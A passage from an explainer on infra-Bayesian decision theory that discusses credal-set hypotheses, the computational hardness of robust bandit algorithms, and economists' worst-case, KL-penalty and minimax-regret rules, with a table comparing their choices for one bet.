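A second objection is that the designer has to choose credal sets instead of environments, and the true environment may be in none of them. Suppose that 99 per cent of even bits are 1. The first 0 refutes the hypothesis that they all are. A looser hypothesis, that each even bit has at least a 95 per cent chance of being 1, would hold if the exceptions are independent, but it guarantees only 0.9 per pair. It is also an inequality, and Kosoy's lower bound shows that inequalities can be hard to learn in higher dimensions.

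A designer can make every problem realizable by including the set of all distributions as a hypothesis. That hypothesis is always true, but an agent that relies on it never bets, because any bet might lose.

Diffractor and Vanessa answer that their assumption is still much weaker than the Bayesian one. It requires the world to have some simple properties that the agent can exploit, while a Bayesian needs a hypothesis that gets everything right. This comparison seems correct to me, but the designer still has to guess which properties those are.

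The designer also has to decide which possibilities to group in a set and which to weight as separate hypotheses. If Aryal and colleagues had made the safe and risky worlds separate hypotheses, with weights of 99 and 1 per cent, their agent would have made the same choices as the Bayesian agent that kept pulling the trapped arm.

### How hard the computation is

Neither Kosoy's thesis nor the paper with Appel shows that an agent could run these algorithms in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm, for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the hypotheses are linear equations. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and its regret is of order √T.

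An earlier version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds before reconsidering, which led to regret of order T^(2/3). The improved version, which GPT 6 Astra found from the researchers' notes, stops playing an arm as soon as the average outcome differs too much from what the agent expected, so a large difference is detected within a few rounds.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. This case is common because many agents observe one of finitely many things. With these changes, finding the best arm is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis, since it must search for the arm whose worst outcome is best. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which that search is easy but learning is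 still hard.

They reply in part that the alternatives have the same problem. Learning to match the best rule in a class, with no assumptions about the data, is often intractable even when the realizable version is easy. If there are only a few arms, an agent can use a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, which is fast and doesn't need credal sets.

### Economists' rules for agents who doubt their models

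Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that the worst-case rule follows from a set of axioms about preferences, much as expected utility does. In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2014), Gilboa argues more broadly that an agent can be rational without being Bayesian, contrary to a common view among economists.

Other rules are less severe. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's agents start from one model they consider roughly right and look for the worst alternative, penalizing each one for its KL divergence from that model. The cautious players in Formenti's games reason similarly. Under Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, an agent instead picks the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best action.

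These rules can lead to different decisions about a single bet on an odd-numbered bit. Suppose the agent's best model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a 1, but the agent thinks any probability from 0.4 to 1 is possible.

| Rule | Result for the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.7 | 0.40 | Bet |
| Worst case from 0.4 to 1 | −0.20 | Decline |
| Worst case with a penalty of 1 × KL divergence | −0.07 | Decline |
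| Worst case with a penalty of 2 × KL divergence | 0.17 | Bet |
| Minimax regret from 0.4 to 1 | Largest regret 0.2, against 1 for declining | Bet |

The penalty reflects how much the agent trusts its model, and someone has to choose it, as with the limits of a credal set. In Lanzani's model of an agent that fears misspecification, the data help to set it. An infra-Bayesian agent has no central model, and it treats 0.4 and 1 alike until the data favour a hypothesis with a narrower range.
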